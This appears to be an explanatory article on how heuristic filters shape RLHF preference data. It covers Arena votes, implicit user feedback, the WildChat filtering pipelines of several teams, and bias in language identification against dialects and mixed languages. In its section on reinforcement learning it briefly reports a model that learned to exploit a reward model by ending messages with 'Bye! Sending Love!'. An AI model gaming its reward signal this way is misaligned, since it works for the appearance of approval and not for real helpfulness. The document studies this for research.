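# Heuristic filters that decide whose feedback counts in model training

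## Where training feedback comes from and what a filter does to it

A feedback filter is a rule that keeps, drops or down-weights people's feedback before developers train a model on it. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that stage a model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so developers train it further, partly on people's opinions of its answers. This further training is called post-training, and the best-known method that uses those opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside imitation of written examples and practice on tasks with checkable answers. Other AI models now make some of the judgments that people used to make, but Lambert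 reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Developers ask for opinions because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. The data therefore usually consists of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred (or "chosen") and the other as rejected. The marks are relative, so the chosen answer is judged better than the rejected one, but both may be wrong.

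### Three sources of feedback

The oldest source of training feedback is the annotator, a person paid to rate or compare model outputs. An annotator typically reads or holds a conversation, sees two candidate answers, and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie, but trained only on which answer was preferred, so the strength of the preference was lost. Buyers routinely discard some of this data. In Lambert's account of a small six-week contract worth about $500,000, the buyer expects to reject a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality.

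Public votes come from websites such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. This filter guards against people voting for a brand they recognize.

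Arena ranks models, but its data also reach the people who train them. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together accounted for 62.8% of Arena's data, and found that mixing such data into training raised a model's results on a related test by 112% in relative terms, with little benefit on other tasks. That experiment trained the model to imitate the conversations, so it is better evidence of the value of visitors' questions than of their votes. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used votes directly. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model, received the public's votes on it, and trained it further. Eight of the ten models then came closer to a reference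 model in people's ratings, after adjustment for answer length and formatting.

The third source is ordinary users, who are mostly trying to get something done and give feedback in passing. Some of them tap a button, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) uses the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant. Most feedback, though, has to be inferred from what users type next. For *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026), a model classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

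This kind of feedback is uneven even before filtering. Hearts are concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional companionship. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied clicks, copies and skips in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They point out that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction, and that a missing reaction doesn't prove that the user disliked the answer.

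A user also normally sees only one answer, so the developer has no second answer to pair with it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the answer in light of the user's complaint, then marked the rewrite as chosen and the original as rejected. Other researchers didn't use pairs. Han and colleagues labelled each answer by whether it had received a heart, and Peng and colleagues sorted reactions into four levels of satisfaction.

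### From pairs to a trained model

Pairs cover only the answers that somebody happened to compare. To judge new answers, developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. It is usually a language model altered to put out a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

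P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards one as A pulls ahead. For every pair in the data, training computes the probability that the current scores give to the choice the person actually made, and adjusts the model to make that probability higher. (In technical terms, it minimises the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).)

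Suppose that 100 people compare a long answer A with a short answer B, and 60 of them prefer A. The best-fitting scores give A a 0.6 probability of being preferred, which requires its score to be ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than B's. If a filter drops 20 of the 40 people who preferred B, perhaps because they write short messages and fail a minimum-length rule, 60 votes for A and 20 for B remain. The probability rises to 0.75 and the gap grows to ln(60/20), or about 1.10. The reward model now favors the long answer much more strongly, although nobody has changed their mind. Real reward models are trained on many different questions and rarely have 100 votes on one, but a filter shifts their scores in the same way, against whatever the removed votes tended to favor.

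One of the two main ways to use the result is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgments, and a chat model can learn to exploit it. Han and colleagues saw a model trained too heavily on predicted hearts end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!".

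The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. It replaces the score with β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Both methods use the same Bradley-Terry formula, so a vote that a filter removes is missing from both.

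### Where filters act

A developer can filter at any point between the person and the finished pair, and the unit a rule acts on determines how much data each match removes. Production systems combine several rules. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The pipeline first removes conversations for privacy and safety reasons, then thins out near-duplicates, adjusts the mix, and later applies further rules to the comparisons.

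| Unit | Example of a rule | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Huang and colleagues leave out every vote from a browser whose votes mostly came too fast for reading | All of that voter's votes, including any careful ones |
| Conversation | Nie and colleagues let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations | The surplus from the most popular characters |
| Message | Peng and colleagues exclude follow-up messages without a clear view of the answer | The reactions of people who hint or simply move on |
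| Pair | Nie and colleagues remove comparisons whose answers differ too much in length or number of emoji | Comparisons in which brevity or tone may have been the point |

Routine data-cleaning rules can remove more than half of the feedback. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) began with 135,634 public votes from Arena and kept only single-question conversations, the first vote in each, votes that picked a winner, and texts below a length limit. This left 65,636 votes, or 48%. The study used the votes to test automated judges and trained nothing on them, but a developer who wants clean pairs for training would use much the same rules. Keeping only votes that picked a winner excludes "both are bad" votes, which express a clear opinion that a pair with one winner and one loser cannot record.

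A filter can drop a vote, which gives it a weight of zero, or down-weight it to something between zero and one. If the 20 suspect voters in the example above had each counted for half a vote, the count would have been 60 to 30 and the probability 0.67 instead of 0.75. Developers also weight whole sources against each other. Nie and colleagues made annotators' rankings the main reward and gave users' reactions a supporting role, because the reactions stayed "inherently noisy despite extensive filtering".

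Han and colleagues worried more specifically that users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right. They tried to filter out the affected data, saw only marginal improvement, and left most of it in, partly to avoid introducing biases they could not foresee. They controlled the problem by giving helpfulness as annotators judged it a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and predicted hearts either 0.1 or 0.3. Hearts from live users rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, but the higher weight reduced helpfulness more. Choosing a weight therefore also means deciding how far users' wishes should count against annotators' instructions, though the decision is less visible than when data is deleted.

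### Two errors

A filter can mistakenly keep bad feedback, such as random clicks, automated votes or attempts to manipulate the model. It can also remove sincere, usable feedback, an error called false exclusion. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because filters rely on proxies for sincerity, such as reading time, and sincere and careless voters overlap on those proxies. A minimum reading time of two seconds lets many careless voters through. A minimum of thirty seconds stops most of them, but it also excludes fast readers and anyone who spotted a fatal mistake in the first line. Reducing both errors requires better information.

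The vote checks of Huang and colleagues show how hard it is to tell whether a filter is sensible or too strict, because the published totals fit both about equally well. In their first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) passed. They also included test questions with one off-topic answer, and voters got 100 of 102 right. If nearly everyone was paying attention, many of the 394 discarded votes were probably sincere. But an off-topic answer is easy to spot, and a voter can pass that test without reading two good answers closely enough to compare them.

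Peng and colleagues openly accepted losing faint praise in order to keep out wrong labels. Their classifier filed a message as neutral unless there was strong evidence of an opinion. They then recovered some of the lost praise by counting a neutral reaction as positive if the user had clearly praised an answer on the same topic within two turns. This added about 12,310 cases and enlarged the positive set by 29%.

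How much harm false exclusion does depends on how useful user feedback is, and the evidence on that conflicts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Results like these are a fair reason to filter. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results are partly due to flawed measurement. A strong model fixed 89% of the problems in real conversations when they gave it the user's complaint, and 70% without it. Yet when only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time. An AI also judged whether problems were fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations, so the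 exact figures deserve some caution. The complaint also helped on deliberately damaged answers, where agreement with the human check was high.

The number of people also matters, independently of the number of messages. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and got better reward models from the sets with ten times as many users.

### Implicit value judgments

Some filtering rules are implicit value judgments, meaning that they are presented as technical but decide whose wishes the model will learn. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, kept a piece of feedback only if it should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and 47.9% of the feedback passed. Their example of feedback to remove comes from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They class such feedback as subjective and consider it useful for personalising answers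 to that user but wrong for training a general model.

There is a good argument for this rule, since one vegan's request is no reason to give everybody vegan recipes. But the model's default recipe also suits only some people, and those people have no reason to correct it. If the rule removes every correction like the vegan's, the default stays the same no matter how many people would have changed it. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the filter's verdicts in a sample of 165, which shows that the filter mostly applied the rule as intended, but not whether the rule was the right one.

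A very small part of the data can contain a value judgment. Peng and colleagues let a model overrule users who had complained about a refusal, on the ground that the refusal was correct, in about 572 cases out of a final set of some 186,000. With those corrections, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal of a sensitive request in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right one, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. That trade-off may be well worth making, but it is a decision about how to balance caution against helpfulness, and it went into the data as a correction of noise.

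Filtering can still be legitimate, since a developer who kept all feedback would give the most influence to whoever clicks most. But any filter raises the questions of whose feedback it excludes and how anyone could tell. The second question is hard to answer because the people a filter removes are missing from the data that others later examine. A total such as 1,291 out of 1,685 shows how many people were removed, but no one can tell who the other 394 were unless someone recorded it.

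## One filtering pipeline, rule by rule

Jin and colleagues, a team from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, published the rules that decided whose conversations their model would learn from. Most of these rules are also used by other developers. The team worked from WildChat, the public collection that Peng and colleagues also used. Several other teams have filtered the same conversations for different purposes, and comparing their choices helps to show which rules are necessary for any use of the data and which only suit a particular project.

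### WildChat and the people in it

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, collected the WildChat conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to share their conversations. The first large release has just over a million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

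WildChat has no accounts or user names, only hashed IP addresses. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and hashing replaces it with a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. Researchers treat each code as one user, which is a rough approximation. A person who chats from home and from a phone counts as two users, and an office sharing one connection counts as one. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and considered hashed addresses far less reliable than Microsoft's logins and cookies. To remove shared networks, they dropped every address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 of some 1.8 million addresses, but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total.

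The people behind the addresses aren't typical chatbot users either. Ai2 warns that the service mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model sort conversations by purpose. By the end of their study period in 2024, users asked the chatbot to write something in 55.3% of WildChat conversations, compared with 11.6% on Copilot. They looked up a simple fact in 16.6% of WildChat conversations, compared with 49.2% on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its casual ones. A filter can only select from the people who used the service, so even a perfect one would not make WildChat representative.

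### The six rules

Jin and colleagues kept a fifth of WildChat back for testing and used the rest for training. They give six rules for choosing conversations, with data quality and relevance as the general purpose:

1. Exclude prompts that are not in English, going by WildChat's own language labels. They give no separate reason.
2. Remove instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. These usually open with a standard text that tells the chatbot to act as a writer of image prompts. Again they give no separate reason.
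3. Keep only users with at least three conversations, so that there is enough material to infer a "persona", a short summary of how that user likes the assistant to respond.
4. Discard users with more than 100 conversations, because programs often generate such traffic and the results are poor and "misaligned with real human needs".
5. Exclude conversations of more than ten turns, to keep the data focused and coherent.
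6. Have a language model pick out the users who provide meaningful feedback. They do not define "meaningful".

Jin and colleagues required at least three conversations per user because they wanted a model that adapts to each user, and a persona drawn from a single conversation would be mostly guesswork. The rule doesn't test whether a one-time visitor's complaint was sincere or correct, and a developer who trained on ordinary preference pairs, without personas, would not need it. The upper limit of 100, by contrast, is meant to keep out traffic that expresses nobody's preferences.

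Convenience is the most likely explanation for the English-only rule, though this is a guess. The reason for the Midjourney rule is easier to infer. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, identifies Midjourney prompts as a distinct topic cluster in WildChat, so removing them keeps one popular template from taking up too much of the training data. It also removes those users' feedback on the image prompts they received.

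The ten-turn limit removes the longest conversations, although users correct the model most in long ones. The team reports that 26.5% of user messages across WildChat retry an earlier request with some feedback, and that the share is 83% after the fifth turn. A conversation that runs to eleven turns loses all of its messages, including the early ones. Such conversations are probably few, since the average is 2.54 turns, but they contain an unusually high proportion of the feedback the team was looking for.

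The rules also interact. If the language rule runs first, a bilingual user with two conversations in English and five in Spanish is left with two and fails the minimum of three, although seven would have been ample for a persona. A user with 90 conversations in English and 30 in French, however, stays under the limit of 100 only if the French ones are removed first. Hashed addresses add to the problem, because a person with two conversations at home and two on a phone counts as two users, who both fail the minimum. Jin and colleagues list the language rule first, but they do not state that the list gives the order of the steps.

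The paper also doesn't report how many users each rule removed. It gives only a final count: the version of the model that learned from complaints was trained on a few exchanges from each of 1,268 users. That count doesn't show whether most removals came from the rule on language, activity or meaningful feedback.

### From users to pairs

Before feedback that passed the six rules could enter training, a model sorted the users' follow-up messages. Only retries with feedback went on to the rewriting step, which excluded new requests (40.4% of all user messages), bare repetitions (4.8%) and praise (1.25%).

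The users had been talking to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues were training one of Meta's Llama models and did not want to train it on ChatGPT's output. They therefore kept only the users' messages and had the Llama model write new answers. This matters for interpreting the results because the users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, while the rejected answer in each resulting pair came from Llama and may not have the same fault.

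Llama next rewrote its answer to address the complaint, and a reward model scored both versions with the user's persona as context. If the rewrite scored lower than the original, the team discarded the pair, so that complaint never reached training. The remaining pairs also had to meet limits on the length and score of the rejected answer and on the gap between the two scores.

Jin and colleagues justify this step by saying that conversation data are noisy. Their examples are low-quality prompts, harmful feedback, feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests, and "signals misaligned with common expectations". The last example fits poorly with a method meant to adapt to individuals. When the team inferred the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% favored expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones, while 84.5% wanted a serious tone and 4.9% a casual and humorous one. A request for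 jokes departs from what most users expect, but it is the kind of preference a personal assistant should learn.

The persona reduces this conflict by giving the reward model a description of the user it is scoring for, so in principle the model can rate a joke highly for someone who likes jokes. A general-purpose reward model may not do this in practice, and Jin and colleagues did not measure whether unusual preferences were kept after scoring as often as common ones.

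### What the experiments tested

The trained model did much better than the untrained Llama model on the team's own test. Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users, held back the last five conversations of each, and had each model answer every turn. OpenAI's o3 then chose between that answer and ChatGPT's original one. Before training, the Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons. After training on filtered rewrites, and with the user's persona added to its instructions, it won 54.9%. Ten people also judged 50 turns each, and the trained model beat the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

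The method also raised the win rate from 20.9% to 35.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of instruction-following that involves no particular users. A second version, which did not depend on complaints, generated 64 answers to each prompt and had the reward model pick the best and worst for that user's persona. This version reached 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but the same procedure without personas reached 77.0%, so personas added almost nothing there. They did help on the WildChat test, mainly in matching answers to the user's tastes.

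Users' complaints account for only part of the improvement. In one comparison, Llama wrote its new answers from scratch, without seeing the complaint, while the rest of the pipeline stayed the same. The model trained on those answers won 46.3% on the WildChat test, compared with 52.0% for the model trained on complaint-guided rewrites (both without a persona at test time). The model trained without complaints therefore gained 13.8 points over the original model, compared with 19.5 for the complaint-guided one.

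To find out what filtering contributed, Jin and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the loss. Without the reward-model filter, training on rewrites improved the model by only 2.5 points on the WildChat test and 3.3 on standard tests. With the filter the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. (The detailed results imply 22.4 and 22.1 for the filtered version, so there is an inconsistency somewhere, but the contrast is far too large for it to matter.)

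The ablation supports a narrower claim than the team's conclusion that human interaction data are noisy and need quality filtering. That conclusion implies that the problem lies with the users, but the reward model was scoring rewrites by Llama, a fairly small model, of answers the users had never seen. A rewrite may be bad because the user's complaint was bad, because Llama handled a sound complaint clumsily, or because the complaint fitted ChatGPT's answer but not Llama's. The filter discards all three, and the experiment doesn't show how many there were of each.

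The ablation also doesn't test the six rules, because both the filtered and the unfiltered version used data only from people who had already passed them. Jin and colleagues did not train a version that included Spanish conversations, one-time visitors, or users with 120 conversations, so the gain of about 20 points is no evidence for excluding any of these.

Their test would have had trouble detecting harm from the activity rules in any case. The 100 test users all had at least ten conversations and had given substantial feedback, a stricter standard than the one for training. They needed a longer history because the test uses five conversations for judging and some earlier ones for inferring a persona. But this meant the test could not show whether the model had become worse for people who use it only once or twice.

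### Many users or many messages

Another experiment gives a reason to worry about rules that remove whole users. Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 users with equal amounts of data from just ten users who had many conversations each. The data from 1,268 users consistently produced the better model, and the advantage held as the amount of data grew. Peng and colleagues, as described above, found the same when they multiplied the number of users by ten. Two teams using different training methods agree, so a new user likely contributes something that more messages from existing users do not replace. If so, removing a user with two conversations harms the model more than removing two conversations from a user with many.

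It's hard to say how much more, because ten users is an extreme case and people with very many conversations may differ in other ways, such as by bringing the same kind of task again and again. All 1,268 users had also passed the same six rules, so the experiment shows the value of variety only among English-speaking repeat users. To test directly what other users would add, one could simply include the pairs from one-time visitors, leave the persona blank, and see whether the model improves.

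### How other teams filtered the same conversations

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied how well models can infer lasting facts about real people, so they too needed users with a history. They kept only conversations entirely in English, which excluded translation tasks with foreign text, and grouped them by user, which gave 98,334 users. Removing accounts that kept repeating the same passages left 92,557. They then required users to have at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, which removed 82% of the remaining users and left 16,573. Finally, they excluded users who seemed to be treating the chatbot as a programming interface or trying to get around its safety rules (jailbreaking).

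Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a model to imitate users so that assistants could practice on it. A single message from a stranger is a good example for that purpose, and they set no minimum amount of use. To avoid repetition, they removed every conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the collection, because people often copy and paste formulaic requests. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, also built an imitation user, but for longer exchanges, so they dropped every conversation with only one user message.

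Peng and colleagues needed answers that their reward model could judge from the text. They excluded requests that depended on images, web searches or outside documents, along with questions such as "Who are you?", queries of fewer than five words and histories of more than 20 turns. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of where conversations go wrong, left out immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Hicke and Tomlinson, who wanted to describe how people's habits change, filtered the least.

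| Team | Purpose | Main rules | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Train a model to adapt to each user | English; 3 to 100 conversations per user; at most 10 turns; meaningful feedback | 1,268 users in training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test how well models infer facts about users | English throughout; no scripted accounts; at least 3 conversations and more than 15 messages | 98,334 users, then 92,557, then 16,573 |
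| Suh and colleagues | Imitate users | No duplicates; English; no common seven-word sequence in the first message | 2,110,103 conversations, then 1,016,665 in English, then 247,830 |
| Gul and colleagues | Imitate users over several turns | At least two user messages, on top of an earlier project's rules | 199,249 of 3,199,860 conversations |
| Peng and colleagues | Train a reward model | English and Chinese; at most 20 turns; no images, tools or outside documents | About 186,000 labeled answers |
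| *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* | Study failures | English; no immediate refusals; nothing adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable | A random 100,000, drawn after exclusions from 478,498 in English |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Track changes in users' habits | All languages; no probable shared networks | 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses |

The figure of 3,199,860 already reflects some filtering. Suh and colleagues note that this version of WildChat-4.8M omits 1.54 million toxic conversations, so everything in the table that draws on it depends on an earlier judgment about content.

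Most of the disagreements between the filters follow from their different purposes, and none depend on whether a visitor was sincere. Gul and colleagues reject conversations with only one user message as too short. Jin and colleagues reject those above ten turns as too long, while Peng and colleagues allow up to twenty. One-time visitors are useful to Suh and colleagues but not to Zhang and colleagues.

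A language filter that keeps English is the closest thing to a common rule, and the reasons given for it are weak. Peng and colleagues explain that their study focused on English and Chinese, which restates the choice more than it justifies it. Suh and colleagues' filter removed 52% of the conversations that reached it, and they acknowledge that it is still unknown whether their findings hold in other languages.

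The same rule can also affect different datasets very differently. The seven-word rule removed 36% of the English conversations in the older WildChat release and 76% in the newer one. Part of the difference is real, since Hicke and Tomlinson traced large spikes in the later data to identical templates for tasks such as translation. Part may come from the rule's fixed limit of 100 occurrences. The newer set had about twice as many English conversations, so an ordinary phrase would reach the limit sooner. The share removed also depends on whether one counts users or conversations. Zhang and colleagues' test for scripts removed just 6% of users from the older release.

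A minimum of three conversations per address would remove at least 81% of the addresses in the newer release, as cleaned by Hicke and Tomlinson. That version averages 1.38 conversations per address, and every address has at least one, so at most 19% can have three or more.

Filtering can also be one step towards a more varied dataset, if that is the goal. Zhang and colleagues measured how much users differed from one another by comparing the facts and preferences that a model had inferred about each. On their scale, where higher means more varied, unfiltered WildChat users scored 0.656, no higher than some artificial datasets, partly because so many of them only talked about coding. A filtered set of 5,000 users scored 0.737, but the team had also selected those users for variety, so the filtering rules alone don't explain the increase.

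The 1,268 users in Jin and colleagues' data are about 1.3% of the 98,334 that Zhang and colleagues report, but this is at best a rough estimate of the share of users who passed the filters. Jin and colleagues trained on only 80% of the data, applied further filters to the pairs, and may have taken a sample at some point. Zhang and colleagues seem to have counted their users after the language check, so their figure is not the number of people in WildChat.

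Researchers also reuse rules from earlier projects. Gul and colleagues built on the filtering scheme of an earlier simulator, and Jin and colleagues took their limits for scoring pairs from a method for selecting good prompts. A developer who trained a general assistant on the 1,268 users' data would also inherit the minimum of three conversations, even without the personas that were the reason for it.

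## Language restrictions

Most of the teams that filtered WildChat kept only conversations in English, or in English and one other language. A million conversations are too many to sort by hand, so the teams relied on language identification software. "English only" therefore means text that a particular program labels as English, which excludes some people who write in English and includes some who don't.

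### How a program recognizes English

Most large projects use character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. The run "ing" is common in English, for example, and "sch" in German. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, explain that more powerful classifiers exist but are too slow and expensive for very large collections. During training, the classifier processes labeled text in many languages and learns how strongly each run of letters points to each language. For a new text it combines this evidence into a score s for every language it covers, then usually turns the scores into probabilities:

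P(English) = exp(s_English) / Σ exp(s_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the languages on the program's list. The language with the highest probability becomes the label, and its probability is the confidence score. A filter keeps the text if the label is English and the score is above a threshold. Penedo and colleagues report a threshold of 0.65 for English in FineWeb, a collection of web text for training language models. Two older collections each used a single threshold for every language, one 0.7 and the other 0.5.

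Because the probabilities add up to one, a higher probability for one language leaves less for the others. Suppose a message that is half English and half Spanish gets 0.55 for English and 0.40 for Spanish. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 keeps it as English, but one with a threshold of 0.65 drops it. If a text is in a language that isn't on the list, any label it gets will be wrong.

One threshold also doesn't suit every language. When Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text filtered at different thresholds, Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili did best at about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the text labeled as Swahili. A developer who collects feedback in several languages and applies the English threshold throughout could lose most of the feedback in smaller languages.

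WildChat has one language label for each conversation, so labeling also requires summarizing the messages, for instance by taking the language that the program detected most often. If a user writes short instructions in English and pastes in long Spanish emails, the label may depend on whether the program counts messages or characters.

### Mixed languages and translation

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, and a classifier that gives one label cannot represent this. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested whether a classifier's two most probable languages were the two that a mixed sentence contained. Across ten language pairs, most classifiers scored close to zero. The best result was 16%, for Basque and Spanish, and no classifier reached 0.5% for English and Hindi. The classifiers found one of the two languages about half the time, with a strong bias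 towards dominant languages such as English. An English-only filter may therefore keep one message that mixes Hindi and English and drop the next, although the user wrote both in the same way.

Labeling every word separately would avoid this. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) uses a language model to label each word in chats that mix languages, after starting with English word lists and ready-made classifiers. With word labels, a developer could keep every conversation in which the user's instructions are mostly in English, whatever else it contains.

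Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach and required conversations to be "entirely in English". The language model that applied this rule had instructions to allow code, names and borrowed words such as "café", but a single coherent phrase in another language was enough to fail the check. Jin and colleagues quote a WildChat user who asks, in English, how to say "I am also a kid" in Viennese dialect. The chatbot's answer contains a sentence of dialect, so the conversation should fail.

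The strict check made sense for Zhang and colleagues, whose annotators were fluent in English and had to read the conversations. In a dataset for training a general assistant, it would remove feedback from people who are learning a language or need help with a letter in a foreign language, and from the users best placed to notice a bad translation.

### Unusual spelling, Latin letters and short texts

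People often type Russian, Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters because their keyboard makes that easier or their friends do the same. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) converted text in five languages from Cyrillic into Latin letters and ran four common language classifiers on it. The classifiers were almost perfect on the original text, but after the conversion three scored zero in every case and the fourth recognized only some of the Russian and Bulgarian. Tichý and Libovický don't report which wrong labels the texts received, so it's unclear how many would have passed as English.

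Smaller spelling changes lowered scores less. Most classifiers still scored above 0.80 (out of 1) on Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese without their accents, and they scored between 0.72 and 0.98 on English with digits in place of some letters, as in "n00b". Every classifier failed when there were spaces between all the letters of a word. Tichý and Libovický produced these variants with software, and real users are less consistent, so the scores are only a rough guide to performance on chats.

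Informal text is difficult for language classifiers even in ordinary spelling. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight classifiers on web text in 109 languages, labeled by volunteers who were mostly native speakers of the language they worked on. It measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the text in a language and seldom gives that label to anything else. GlotLID, which covers more than 1,800 languages, averaged 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, counting only the languages it covers. Ojo and colleagues found a similar drop for GlotLID, from 93.3 on translated sentences to 71.8 on tweets.

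These averages give every language equal weight, so they are a poor guide to how often a classifier misses English. English is one of the easier languages to identify because it has so much training text. GlotLID's errors on English texts in the *CommonLID* test included labeling a list of football clubs as Banjar (a language of Borneo) and the title of a piano quartet as Afrikaans. Both texts are short and consist mostly of names, which carry little information about the language around them.

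Feedback is often short. Jin and colleagues quote one complaint in full: "i said 2000 + word". If a developer labels the language of whole conversations, the surrounding text helps identify such a message as English. But if the developer labels each message separately, the filter is more likely to drop complaints than the long requests that led to them.

Large language models do not necessarily identify languages more accurately than specialized classifiers. On a sample covering 76 widely supported languages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an F1 score of 91.8 for GPT-5 and 93.5 for GlotLID, which uses far less computing power. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. Newer large language models may well do better.

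### People who write English and fail the test

The best evidence on dialect comes from older studies of African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) found that langid.py, a popular classifier, labeled 13.2% of tweets in this variety as something other than English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in the English associated with white Americans. They also read 300 tweets that three classifiers had rejected and found that only three were clearly in another language.

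Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, repeated the test with 20,000 tweets and compared only messages of similar length. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each program recognized as English, first for African American English and then for white-associated English.

| Program | Up to 5 words | 6 to 10 words | More than 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
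| langid.py | 68.0 / 70.8 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 96.2 / 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 / 77.9 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 / 94.2 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 / 73.7 | 87.5 / 91.5 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

The gap is largest for messages of five words or fewer in every program except langid.py. Messages this short made up 41.7% of the African American English tweets in the collection. An analyst who used Twitter's own labels to keep only English messages would underestimate how often African American speakers expressed an opinion in these short messages by 27%, relative to white speakers.

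The gap in accuracy between African American English and white-associated English is small on longer texts, and it reverses with Twitter's labels. This is reassuring for filters that label whole conversations, but even a small gap in accuracy can mean that one group is excluded far more often. On messages of more than 15 words, langid.py wrongly rejected 3.8% of African American English and 0.2% of white-associated English, a 19-fold difference.

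A filter with a lower confidence threshold would still discard some of these messages. Blodgett and O'Connor give the example "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", which langid.py labeled as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. "Af" and "den" are common words in Danish but hardly occur in the standard English the classifier was trained on, which is why its confidence was so high.

The tweets date from 2013 and the tests of commercial programs from 2017, so the exact figures are out of date. Blodgett and O'Connor also didn't know who had written each tweet, so they inferred each tweet's variety of English from words typical of neighborhoods with many Black or white residents. The general problem has lasted, however. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 filters for web text, including language filters, and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream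 English than African American English.

The recent error rates for English as a second language come from speech. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) reports that one program recognized non-native English as English 14%, 57% and 93% of the time in three collections of recordings. The rate was lower for collections with stronger accents. When the program was wrong, it mostly mistook the English for the speaker's first language or a related one. For example, it labeled Spanish-accented English as Catalan.

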